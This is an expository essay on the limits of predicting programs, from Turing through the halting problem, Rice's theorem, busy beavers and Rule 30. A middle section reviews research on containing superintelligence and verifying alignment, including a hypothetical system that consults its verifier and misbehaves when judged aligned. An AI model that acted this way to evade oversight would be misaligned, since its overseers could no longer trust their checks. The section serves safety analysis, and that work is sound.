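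Turing thought some readers would find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, because rules that completely describe how a machine will react, whatever happens to it, seem unable to change. He answered that those rules do not change. Learning alters only rules of a "less pretentious kind", which hold for a while. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. A legislature can pass and repeal laws for two centuries under the same constitution, and someone who has read only the constitution will not know this year's tax rates. Similarly, a learning machine can be fully specified, provided that its input includes everything its teacher does, but someone who knows only its permanent rules will know little about its later behaviour.

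Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what was happening inside it, though the teacher might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. A schoolteacher can likewise be fairly sure that a pupil will get a long division right without knowing what happens in the pupil's head. In the 1949 discussion, Turing remarked that one may "play about" with a machine and get the desired result without knowing the reason. People can therefore predict a result without understanding how the machine produces it, whereas the programmer of the reciprocal understands the method without predicting the digits. Turing's account of the teacher also fits today's trained models, though he had little experimental evidence for it.

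Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which a programmer struggles to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given that struggle, he thought it strange to claim that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do. (He noted in a footnote that Lovelace's own sentence does not contain the word "only".) He added that most programs people could put into a machine would make it do something "that we cannot make sense of at all", or something that looked completely random.

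He offered no evidence for this, but it is plausible if "most" refers to all possible programs, just as most possible strings of letters are gibberish. Programmers do not choose their programs at random, however, so we can infer little from the claim about the programs that people actually write. It does show that someone can load a program without knowing how to order what it does. Anyone can fill a machine's store with digits from a table of random numbers and start it. Every digit will have come from a person, as the source claim requires, but that person will have no idea what the machine is about to do.

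### Which steps survive

Turing accepted step 1 of the inference, that a program's code and input determine everything it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Alan Turing*, a crucial part of his definition of computability is that a table of behaviour totally determines what an automatic machine does.

Turing also accepted step 2, at least for the next state and the one after that. He gave the example of a wheel with three positions that clicks round once a second unless someone holds a lever, and lights a lamp in one of the positions. A table with six entries, one for each combination of wheel position and lever position, is enough to predict everything the wheel will do. He thought this kind of prediction more practical than Laplace's, because small errors about the starting state do not grow. But by his figures the Manchester computer had about 10^50,000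 possible states, so nobody could write out its table. People have to follow the program step by step instead. This works for any stated number of steps, but it doesn't settle whether a machine will ever do a certain thing. Turing had proved in 1936 that no general method can answer every question of that kind.

Turing was less definite about step 3, that the makers can work out the result in time. He wrote that one digital computer could predict another if it calculated quickly enough. A faster machine can therefore predict a slower one, but this doesn't help people who already own the fastest machine and want to know the result of a month's run before the month is over. Turing's remarks give good reason to doubt step 3 in such cases, but he offered no general argument against it.

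Turing refuted step 4, the claim that makers know the outcome because they could work it out. He was a maker who had the rules and was still surprised. A defender can reply that makers know whatever they have actually worked out. That is true, but it doesn't show that a programmed machine can't surprise its makers.

Turing's reply removes the support for step 5 but does not show that it is false, since makers may control a machine without knowing what it will do. Turing described one way to do this in 1947. Programmers would make the Automatic Computing Engine frequently test equations that should hold if all was well. If a test failed, the machine would stop, and a row of neon bulbs would show which test it was. A user could rely on such a check without predicting any of the machine's results. But someone has to know which equations should hold, and that would be hard to determine for a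 machine whose instructions had altered out of all recognition.

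## What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

Following a program step by step may never show whether it will ever do a particular thing. A program still running after a billion steps may stop at the next one or run forever. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. It is undecidable, which means that no single procedure answers it correctly for every program and input.

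The machines in Turing's *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) are meant to print the digits of a number without end, but some get stuck after finitely many digits. Turing showed that no general process can tell which ones will. Later writers restated the result in terms of whether a machine stops, which allows a shorter proof.

### Contradicting the predictor

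The proof depends on giving programs to other programs as input. Turing made this possible by turning every machine's table into a number. He wrote the table as a row of letters and semicolons in a standard form, then replaced each character with a digit from 1 to 7. His machine for printing 0101... becomes a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117. Any program that accepts numbers can take this one as input, or even its own number.

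Suppose somebody claims to have written a perfect predictor. It takes the code of any program, together with an input, and always finishes with a correct verdict, either "stops" or "runs forever". The following steps show that the claim is false:

1. Write a new program, called Contrary, whose input is the code of some program.
2. Have Contrary run the predictor on that code, to get a verdict on what the program would do if it received its own code as input.
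3. If the verdict is "stops", Contrary enters an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own code. The predictor's verdict is then about the very run that is under way.
5. If the verdict is "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if it is "runs forever", Contrary stops. The verdict is wrong in both cases.

Contrary consists of the predictor and a few simple extra lines, so if the predictor existed, Contrary would too. A perfect predictor therefore cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on how the predictor works, so a cleverer method or a faster computer would not help. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every definite method of calculation. If that is right, the result also covers methods that people carry out by hand.

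Contrary's own behaviour can still be worked out. If the predictor returns "stops" for it, anyone who sees the verdict knows that Contrary will run forever. A better predictor could run the old one and reverse its verdict on Contrary, but it would then fail on another program built around the new predictor. Every predictor that always gives a verdict is wrong about some program, but the proof does not produce a single program that defeats every predictor.

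The prediction fails because Contrary has access to it and does the opposite. Predictions about people can fail in the same way. If a waiter tells a stubborn customer that she is going to order the fish, she can order the soup, but he may well be right if he keeps his guess to himself. Similarly, the makers of a program may be able to predict what it will do as long as their prediction does not become part of its input.

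If a program eventually stops, people can confirm this by running it and waiting, but they have no general way to confirm that a program will never stop.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same limit applies to nearly every question about what programs compute. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states his theorem for partial computable functions. A partial computable function is the pairing of inputs with outputs that a program produces, and it is called "partial" because the program may run forever on some inputs and give no output. A property of these functions is non-trivial if some of them have it and others don't. Rice's theorem says that, for every non-trivial property, no algorithm can decide from the code of an arbitrary program whether the function that program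 computes has the property.

One such property is whether a program ever prints 7. Among programs that read a number and, if they stop, print one number as their result, some print 7 for at least one input and others never do, so the property is non-trivial. A detector that could always tell which programs print 7 would also solve the halting problem. For any program M and input x, we can write a program N that ignores its own input, runs M on x without printing anything, and then prints 7. N prints 7 if M stops on x and prints nothing if M runs forever, so the detector's answer for N would show whether M stops on x. No procedure can determine this for every M and x, so the detector cannot exist.

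The proof works for any other non-trivial property with one adjustment. Suppose the function computed by a program that never produces output lacks the property. Choose a program G whose function has the property, and let N run M on x and then do whatever G would do with N's input. If M stops, N computes the same function as G and has the property. If M runs forever, N produces no output and lacks it, so a procedure that decided the property would again solve the halting problem. If the function with no output has the property, the same argument shows that the opposite property is undecidable. The original property is then undecidable too, because a procedure that decides one also decides the other.

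Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give practical examples of undecidable problems in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. One is whether a program accepts exactly one input, which they call the password checker problem. No general test can therefore tell, for every login program, whether it has a second, secret password. It is also undecidable whether two programs halt on exactly the same inputs, so no general test can confirm that a rewritten program still does what the old one did.

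Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes. It does not cover properties of the program's text, such as having at most 100 states, or whether the program stops on a given input within a thousand steps, which people can settle by running it that long. Alfonseca and colleagues omit this restriction when they write that "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine is undecidable, which makes their version of the theorem false.

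### Five states and six

Contrary was written to cause trouble, but very small Turing machines suggest that other programs can be hard to predict too. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó considered all the machines with a given number of states and two symbols, 0 and 1, starting on a tape of zeros. Some run forever. Among those that stop, at least one takes the most steps, and mathematicians call it a busy beaver. S(n) is the number of steps a busy beaver with n states takes.

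Anyone who knows S(n) can determine whether any machine with n states will stop, by running it for S(n) steps. If it is still running after that, it will never stop. A program that calculated S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape. That version of the problem is also undecidable, so no such program exists. People can still work out particular values of S(n) by other means.

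In September 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine whose ten-entry table fits into 34 characters: 1RB1LC_1RC1RB_1RD0LE_1LA1LD_1RZ0LA. The group 1RB means "print 1, move right, go to state B", and Z means "stop". This machine stops after 47,176,870 steps. For decades nobody knew whether another five-state machine ran longer before stopping.

An online collaboration called bbchallenge proved in 2024 that none does. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. There are about 17 trillion possible tables, but many differ only in the names of their states or in entries that the machine never uses, so the collaboration needed to decide whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. It checked the whole argument with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This was the first new busy beaver value in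 more than 40 years. Anyone with an ordinary computer can now find out in about a second whether a five-state machine halts on a blank tape.

Nobody can yet do the same for six states. One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, which members of the collaboration identified in June 2024. bbchallenge explains its behaviour in ordinary arithmetic. A sequence starts at 8, and each later number is the previous one plus half of it, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. A counter starts at 0, goes up by two for every even number and goes down by one for every odd number. The machine stops if the counter reaches −1. After the nine numbers above, the counter is at 12.

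Antihydra probably never stops. If odd and even numbers came up at random, like fair coin tosses, the counter would rise by half a point per number on average, and each extra point would multiply its chance of ever falling to −1 by about 0.62. With the counter at 12, that chance would be about one in 500. Members of the collaboration call such machines "probviously" non-halting. But a fixed rule determines each number from the one before, and nobody has proved that a long enough run of odd numbers never occurs. The difficulty resembles that of the Collatz conjecture.

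The six-state problem was still open in early November 2026. On 30 October, bbchallenge's *BB(6)* listed 608 undecided machines, counting two machines as one if settling either would settle the other. It also gave an informal count of 998. An earlier version of *BB(6)* (2026) had listed 1,314 in January, so the collaboration is making progress, but Antihydra remains undecided. bbchallenge counts 15,743,264 undecided machines with seven states.

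People can also sometimes predict what a program will do when running it to the end is impossible. An example is the longest-running six-state machine known to stop, which a contributor called mxdys found in June 2025. A tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below, gives the height of a second tower of tens, which in turn gives the height of a third. The machine takes more steps than the value of the third tower. No computer could follow it to the end, but people proved that it stops by finding general rules for how its tape changes, which let them skip almost all of the steps. A small program can therefore be hard to predict, but people may still be able to learn what it does without running it.

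### What the theorems leave open

The halting problem and Rice's theorem concern whether a single method can work for all programs. They don't imply that the behavior of a particular program is unknowable. Any single yes-or-no question is decidable in the technical sense, because some program prints the right answer. For whether Antihydra stops, that is either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no", although nobody knows which. The Antihydra question and the Collatz conjecture are therefore unsolved rather than undecidable in this sense, and someone may still solve them.

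A related limit applies to particular programs, but it depends on which axioms people accept. Every trustworthy list of axioms leaves unsettled whether some particular programs stop. If a list settled the matter for every program and input, a computer could print every proof that follows from the axioms, one after another, until it reached a proof about the program it was given. The computer would then be a perfect predictor, which cannot exist. A draft issue of the bbchallenge collaboration's newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), reports a program with 372 states that runs forever, although Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove that it does. Knowing that it never stops therefore requires stronger assumptions.

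The theorems also allow a predictor to return "don't know". Suppose a predictor runs a program for a million steps. If the program stops, the predictor returns "stops". If the program's full state, including the tape, repeats, it returns "runs forever", because a deterministic machine that repeats a state will loop forever. Otherwise it returns "don't know". This predictor is never wrong, even about Contrary. The bbchallenge collaboration combined many such predictors, each recognising certain patterns of endless running, until every five-state machine was settled. The 608 six-state machines are those for which every method so far returns "don't know".

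Real computers also have finite memory, whereas a Turing machine's tape is unlimited. A computer with M bits of memory and no new input has at most 2^M states. If it runs for more than 2^M steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will never stop. We can therefore determine whether any program on such a computer stops by running two copies, one twice as fast as the other, until the faster copy stops or the two reach the same state. This needs little more than twice the original memory, but it can take an enormous amount of time. With 80 bits, enough to store ten letters, there are about 1.2 × 10^24 states, and a supercomputer that checked 10^18 a second would take two weeks. With a million bits, the number of states has 301,030 digits, so the method is impractical for almost any useful computer.

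These results undermine step 2 of the five-step inference, the claim that someone could in principle work out the outcome. A complete specification does not guarantee that there is a way to find out whether a program will ever do something, or whether it will do it on every input. But the makers of a particular program may still have a proof that answers such a question about it.

### Proofs about AI systems

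Alfonseca and colleagues applied these theorems to superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human. They open with Turing's remark that machines often surprised him because he did too little calculation. Their own argument, however, concerns questions that no amount of calculation can settle in general.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" (Alfonseca et al., 2021) asks whether a checking program could decide if running a given program on a given input will harm people. The proof that it can't uses a program that runs some Turing machine in isolation and then performs a harmful action. This program harms people only if the Turing machine halts, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee containment, which it defines as blocking the superintelligence whenever it would do harm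 and allowing it to act otherwise.

The proof shows that no checker is right about every program. An obvious reply is that designers don't need to check every program, because they can choose to build one they can prove things about. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply and rejected it, arguing that a superintelligence would have to take in the state of the world and be able to run any program, since problems such as epidemics and climate change are too hard for restricted systems. They add that its makers would write it in a language that can express any program. But programmers write nearly all software in such languages, including programs whose behaviour they understand completely.

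The argument about running any program is stronger. A universal machine is one fixed program, but no procedure can decide, for every input, whether it will stop. Even so, a program that can calculate anything may have very limited effects on the world. Suppose a program can carry out any calculation, but all it can do with the result is set a valve, and its last few lines reduce any setting above one half to exactly one half. Its makers may not know whether a calculation will ever finish, but they can prove from those lines that the program will never open the valve more than halfway. It is harder to express "never harms people" as a limit of this kind. A superintelligence that gives advice acts through its readers, and the same message may help one reader and harm another.

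The definition of containment also makes the task harder than necessary. A cautious checker could block every action it could not prove harmless. With an adequate definition of harm, it would let no harm through, but it would also block many harmless actions. Computability theory does not settle whether people would accept that loss.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that a judge already exists, meaning a program that looks at an AI system's input and output and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They call a system aligned if every output it could give is acceptable. No verifier can decide this for every system, because somebody could build a system that runs the verifier on the system's own code and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned".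 This system is built the same way as Contrary, except that it misbehaves instead of running forever.

Melo and colleagues argue that designers should build alignment into a system instead of testing arbitrary systems for it. One of their designs checks every output before releasing it and replaces any unacceptable output with a default that passes the check. Every output is then acceptable, whatever the original system does, as long as the system always finishes. Building in a limit can also make it easy to tell whether a system will stop, a question that is undecidable for arbitrary programs. A language model, which writes text one piece at a time, might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers set a maximum length. Connecting the model to a loop that keeps feeding it new tasks may remove the guarantee that it stops, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that eventually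 forces the combined system to stop.

This proves that some aligned systems exist, but only relative to the judge. If the judge accepts something harmful, the filter will too. The default output may also be useless. A program that always returned "I cannot help with that" might pass every check, so the designers still have to show that their provable system does its intended job.

Gumbau Mezquita reads Melo and colleagues as proposing that designers restrict AI systems to finite configurations that always halt. He accepts that people can verify a single fixed system of this kind, but objects that this helps only with that system at that moment. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can compute anything computable and can modify itself without a fixed limit, so a guarantee has to cover whatever it may become. He applies Rice's theorem again to argue that no algorithm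 can decide in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next modification. He also argues that a supervising AGI wouldn't help, because somebody would then have to verify the supervisor.

The same reply applies here, and designers can also choose the rule for modification as well as the original program. For example, a system might accept a change to itself only if a small fixed program has checked a proof that the change is safe. Gumbau Mezquita recognises such arrangements but regards them as sacrificing generality. They do, since the system would have to reject some safe improvements that nobody can prove safe. However, his conclusion that a truly general system cannot have a lasting certificate follows largely from his definition of such a system, which requires unlimited self-modification. Designers who accept some limits may still be able to build a very capable system.

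Researchers have also used Rice's theorem to question whether people could recognise AGI. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is AGI, even if the system itself carries out the procedure. As with safety, this rules out a universal test but leaves open whether someone could establish that a particular system they had built is AGI.

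### Networks that always finish

Most of today's AI models do not meet the conditions of Rice's theorem. A neural network transforms its input through a fixed series of layers, each a set of simple arithmetic operations, and always finishes. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) notes that language models with a fixed limit on input length and finite numerical precision are not strictly Turing-complete, meaning they cannot carry out every computation a Turing machine can. People can in principle check every input to such a model. But there are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the practical question is whether any method is much faster than trying them all.

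A common type of network consists of units that output zero if their total input is negative and pass the total on unchanged if it is positive, so each unit is either off or on. For inputs that produce a given pattern of off and on units, the rest of the calculation involves only addition and multiplication by constants, and it is fairly easy to find out whether any of those inputs leads to a bad output. But a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Running the network quickly confirms whether a particular input violates the property, but nobody knows a method that always finds such an input, or shows that there is none, without the worst-case time growing faster than any fixed power of the network's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method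 exists, though nobody has proved it.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites this result alongside a stronger one for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, considered transformers that accept or reject strings of symbols. They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any string is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the transformer's size. Unlike the result of Katz and colleagues, this one shows that the problem is hard without relying on an unproved belief. The proof uses small transformers that can count to doubly exponential numbers, such as 2^(2^N), while their size grows only moderately with N. For N = 10, that number has 309 digits. The shortest string such a transformer accepts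 may have a length comparable to that number, so a search through shorter strings would find nothing.

This matters less for models in use, because no model could receive a string that long. If the question covers only inputs that fit within a model's limit, anyone can again confirm a bad input with a single run, and the difficulty is closer to that of the simpler networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues also studied transformers with "hard" attention, in which each step uses only one earlier or later position in the text. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) acknowledges that actual transformers use soft attention, which blends information from many positions, but notes that they often concentrate on very few.

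Agarwal combines the hardness results with an argument about testing. In the example, a system reads a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. It must output 1 for at least 95 per cent of numbers, so a threshold of 0.04 is acceptable and one of 0.06 is not. Systems with these two thresholds differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same results from both. More tests narrow the gaps between the tested numbers but never remove them. Agarwal concludes that no practical checker can approve every acceptable system and reject every unacceptable one.

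The argument assumes that the checker learns about the system only by trying inputs, so it limits prediction from the outputs. Someone who can read this system's code can find the threshold and settle the question at once. Developers of a large network can also read its code, including every weight, so the testing argument does not apply to them. The results about computational difficulty still do, and nobody knows how to read the answer off billions of weights in the same way.

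Agarwal agrees that weaker guarantees are possible. A checker can always be right if its users accept that it may take exponentially long. It can also be fast and never approve a bad system if they accept that it will fail to approve some good ones. Großmann likewise writes that these are "general worst-case results" and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. He adds that worst cases still matter for a general guarantee, which has to hold even in rare and difficult cases. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes much further, calling its five mathematical arguments against alignment "an airtight case" and claiming that the barriers remain even if people tolerate a small rate of error. But a result about the hardest systems in a class cannot show that the particular system a designer has chosen is among them.

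Researchers have proved properties of some neural networks despite the worst-case results. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) developed a faster way to calculate guaranteed limits on an attention layer's output. They used it to certify more of the behaviour of models that classify small images, such as handwritten digits and items of clothing. Any certificate the method gives is correct, but it can fail to certify a sound model. These models are far smaller than everyday language models, and according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), researchers have so far addressed the verification of transformers only "sparingly".

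Developers of large models also have less freedom than the reply suggests to choose a program whose behaviour they can prove. They choose the network's structure and training method, but training sets the weights, and it normally rewards good performance on examples, whether or not anyone can prove anything about the result. Developers could train smaller or simpler networks that are easier to check, or surround a large one with a filter whose behaviour they can prove, but either choice may reduce performance.

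## Programs whose outcome can be learned only by running them

The makers of a program that always finishes have at least one sure way to learn its result, which is to run it. They may have no quicker way. A process is computationally irreducible if no method finds its later states substantially faster than running it step by step. Someone who writes an irreducible program can accept step 2 of the five-step inference, that the outcome can be worked out in principle, and still fail at step 3, because the answer arrives no sooner than the program delivers it.

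The physicist Stephen Wolfram gave the idea its name and its boldest form. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, observed that much of physics consists of shortcuts. An astronomer can predict where a planet will be in a century by putting the date into a formula, without calculating its position at every second in between. He argued that such a shortcut requires a more sophisticated calculation than the system itself can perform. Nothing can perform more sophisticated calculations than a general-purpose computer, so a computer "can determine the outcome of its own evolution only by explicitly following it through". He suspected that most natural systems also have no shortcut.

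The argument about general-purpose computers shows that no shortcut works for every program such a machine might run, but many of its programs may still have one. For example, anyone who reads a program that counts to a billion and then prints 0 can predict its result at once. Wolfram also expected irreducibility in systems that may not be general-purpose computers, and his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* turned this into a general principle. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, state it as the claim that simulating most non-trivial systems takes roughly as many steps as the systems themselves take. They find it unclear whether Wolfram meant that no shortcut exists or that nobody knows one, and they prefer the second, weaker reading. On either reading, a programmer who needs the result now has to run the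 program, but on the weaker one somebody may later find a shortcut.

### Two rules for colouring a row

The standard examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and a rule determines the colour of each cell in the next row from the colours of the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours. A rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

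Rule 90 makes a cell black if exactly one of the cells above left and above right is black. Rule 30 also looks at the cell directly above. If that cell or the one above right is black, the new cell takes the opposite colour to the one above left; otherwise it copies the one above left. In symbols this is left XOR (centre OR right), where XOR means "one or the other but not both". Starting from a single black cell, the two rules produce these rows:

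```
row      Rule 90            Rule 30
 0   .......#.......    .......#.......
 1   ......#.#......    ......###......
 2   .....#...#.....    .....##..#.....
 3   ....#.#.#.#....    ....##.####....
 4   ...#.......#...    ...##..#...#...
 5   ..#.#.....#.#..    ..##.####.###..
 6   .#...#...#...#.    .##..#....#..#.
 7   #.#.#.#.#.#.#.#    ##.####..######
```

Rule 90 has a shortcut because it amounts to adding a cell's two neighbours and keeping only whether the sum is odd. Adding neighbours this way builds Pascal's triangle, whose entries are the binomial coefficients C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k things from n. If every other cell in row n is numbered from the left edge, with k running from 0 to n, then cell k is black exactly when C(n, k) is odd. The cells in between are white. For row 6 the coefficients are 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1, and the four odd ones match the four black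 cells in the picture.

A nineteenth-century theorem makes it possible to tell which coefficients in a distant row are odd without calculating them. C(n, k) is odd exactly when n, written in binary, has a 1 in every place where k has a 1. In binary, a million is 11110100001001000000, and 576 is 1001000000. Both 1s in 576 line up with 1s in a million, so cell 576 of row 1,000,000 is black. The number 577 has another 1 in the last place, where a million has a 0, so cell 577 is white. The row contains only 128 black cells, because a million has seven 1s and k can have either a 0 or a 1 in each of those places. Reaching the row by running the rule would take about a trillion cell updates.

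Nobody knows a comparable method for Rule 30. With 1 for black and 0 for white, Natal and Al-saadi (2024), in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, write the rule as left + centre + right + centre × right, where the new cell is black if the total is odd. Under Rule 90, two black cells produce the sum of the patterns each would produce alone. This fails under Rule 30 because the multiplication makes the effect of one cell depend on the colour of another. The centre column in the picture starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 from the top and continues without any apparent pattern. Wolfram reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that 500,025,038 of its first billion cells are black and 499,974,962 are white.

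### What would count as a shortcut

Rule 30 allows a shortcut, so the claim that it allows none is false if read literally. Any five neighbouring cells determine the colour of the cell two rows below the middle one, so a program can use a table with 32 entries to carry out two steps at once. Natal and Al-saadi extended this to k steps, which need a table with 2^(2k+1) entries. Bigger tables skip more rows but take longer to build. With the best choice of k, the time to reach row n grows in proportion to n²/log n instead of n². The saving is tiny in practice. They estimated that a table covering 27 steps would occupy 4.5 petabytes, and that a program using it would overtake a well-written ordinary program after about 60 years.

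A useful definition has to ignore savings like this one. Zwirn and Delahaye tried to write one in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011). They noted that for any single row, there is a very fast program that just prints that row, so the definition must concern a single program that can produce row n for every n.

The definition also had to specify what counts as following the automaton's own path. If a program had to pass through exactly the same rows, a program that calculated slightly altered rows and corrected the last one would count as a shortcut, though it saved no work. A definition based only on speed would leave out the path. The digits of π show that a program can skip earlier steps without a corresponding gain in speed. Until the 1990s, people assumed that nobody could find a distant digit without finding all the earlier ones. In 1995, Simon Plouffe discovered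 how to skip the earlier ones for binary digits, but Wolfram notes that the work still grows at least in proportion to the digit's position.

Zwirn and Delahaye's solution is to ask whether every method is a step-by-step simulation in disguise. Let T(n) be the time that the most efficient simulation takes to reach row n. A program "approximates" the simulation if it meets two conditions:

- On its way to row n it writes down pieces of data r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, one for each earlier row.
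- One fixed program P can turn each piece rᵢ into the true row i, in a time that becomes negligible beside T(n)/n, the average cost of one simulated step.

The automaton is irreducible if every program that can produce row n for every n approximates the simulation in this sense.

Therefore, no program can be substantially faster than the simulation. Any program that produces the rows of an irreducible automaton can be modified to run P on each piece of data as it goes along. The modified program writes out every true row, so it is a simulation and needs at least about T(n) steps. The n runs of P take only a negligible part of that time, so the original program must also need about T(n) steps.

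The definition is too strict for whole rows, however. A machine with the 32-entry table writes only every other row. To recover a missing row i, P would have to write about 2i + 1 cells, which takes as long as an ordinary step and longer than the definition allows. Rule 30 would then count as reducible merely because a machine can skip alternate rows. Giving P more time would solve this but break the proof, since the corrections could then take as long as the whole simulation. The definition works better for one cell in each row, such as the centre cell, because P has only one cell to write.

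Zwirn and Delahaye left open whether any particular process is irreducible, but listed some candidates, including Rule 30 and the powers of 2 written in decimal. The powers of 2 do not belong on the list. Squaring 2^250 gives 2^500, and squaring 2^500 gives 2^1000, so a few multiplications replace hundreds of doublings. With fast multiplication, the time to reach 2^n grows roughly as n log n, while writing out every power up to 2^n takes time proportional to n². If two specialists could overlook such an old shortcut, the absence of a known shortcut for Rule 30 is only moderate evidence that none exists.

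### Problems that nobody can hurry

Mathematicians have proved that some problems have no shortcut. According to the time hierarchy theorem, programs with a longer time limit can solve problems that no program can solve within a shorter one, provided the limits differ by more than a logarithmic factor. For example, Zwirn and Delahaye write that some problems with an input of length n can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in n².

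The proof uses the same trick as Contrary, the program that does the opposite of a halting predictor's prediction. Here, a program D takes another program's code as input, runs that program on its own code for slightly more than n² steps, and returns the opposite answer. Any program that always answers within n² steps disagrees with D when given its own code, so it does not solve the problem that D solves. D needs only a little more time than the programs it contradicts. The full proof adds only some care over constant factors.

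A similar argument shows that no method can greatly speed up a general-purpose computer on all its programs, which supports part of what Wolfram said in 1985. The argument also applies, less precisely, to Rule 110, which Matthew Cook proved can carry out any computation if someone encodes the program in the starting row. Some starting rows therefore make Rule 110 perform calculations that nobody can greatly shorten. But D was written to be hard, and the theorem does not show which ordinary processes are hard. It does not even settle how Rule 110 behaves from a single black cell.

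No such proof exists for Rule 30. In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for the answers to three questions about its centre column: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white cells are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes work at least proportional to n. A "yes" to the last question would still allow a much faster method, since running the rule takes about n² cell updates and a shortcut might need only n.

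A long run of apparent randomness is not proof either. Wolfram describes another automaton, with four colours, whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps a single colour for at least a million. In September 2026 the questions were still open. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) states that its new formulas do not answer them. It does prove that, to find the colour of the nth centre cell, a simple machine that reads the binary digits of n from last to first would need at least 8,191 internal states. This rules out only very simple machines of this type.

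### An exact starting point

Irreducibility can make a program's outcome unpredictable even when people can describe its starting state completely. It is easy to confuse with chaos, which defeats weather forecasters because small errors about the starting state grow. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018) distinguish the two kinds of unpredictability in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*.

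A chaotic system can still have an exact shortcut for finding a later state without running every step. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it, discarding any whole-number part. In binary, each step removes the first digit after the point, so 0.1011001 becomes 0.011001. Someone who has measured the starting number to twenty binary digits, about one part in a million, knows nothing about the state after twenty steps. But someone who knows every digit can find the state after a thousand steps by crossing out the first thousand. Better measurements would help the first person, but not a programmer who starts Rule 30 from one black cell, because the programmer already knows the starting state exactly.

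The philosopher Mark Bedau based a theory of emergence on this kind of obstacle. People call a property of a whole emergent when it seems to go beyond the properties of the parts. In his paper *Weak Emergence* (1997), Bedau called a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rules and the outside conditions, but can be derived from them only by simulation. One of his examples was the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into stable, repeating and steadily moving shapes with 116 live cells in total. The rules and the five starting cells determine both numbers, but nobody would guess either one from reading the rules.

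Bedau could therefore accept that everything in the pattern comes from what somebody put in, while denying that this person knows what will come out. He held that a state's emergence depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, not on whether anyone has been clever enough to find one. But irreducibility is hard to prove, so in most cases nobody can be sure that a state is weakly emergent.

### Blurring the picture

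People seldom need the exact colour of every cell. In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld objected to Wolfram on this ground in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They tried to replace each automaton with a coarser one by grouping N neighbouring cells into one large cell, choosing a way to colour the large cells, and looking only at every Nth row. This "coarse-graining" succeeds if the large cells obey a rule of their own, so that running the original automaton and then coarse-graining the result gives the same picture as coarse-graining the starting row and then running the coarse rule.

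Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and made a large cell black only if all three were black. The large cells then obey Rule 128, in which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black in the row above. A solid black stretch therefore loses one large cell at each end in every coarse step, which covers three steps of Rule 146. If 15 black cells exactly fill five groups, the number of black large cells falls from five to three to one to none, so after nine steps of Rule 146 no solid group is left there. We can predict this without following the small-scale pattern, though the coarse rule leaves out everything else about that pattern.

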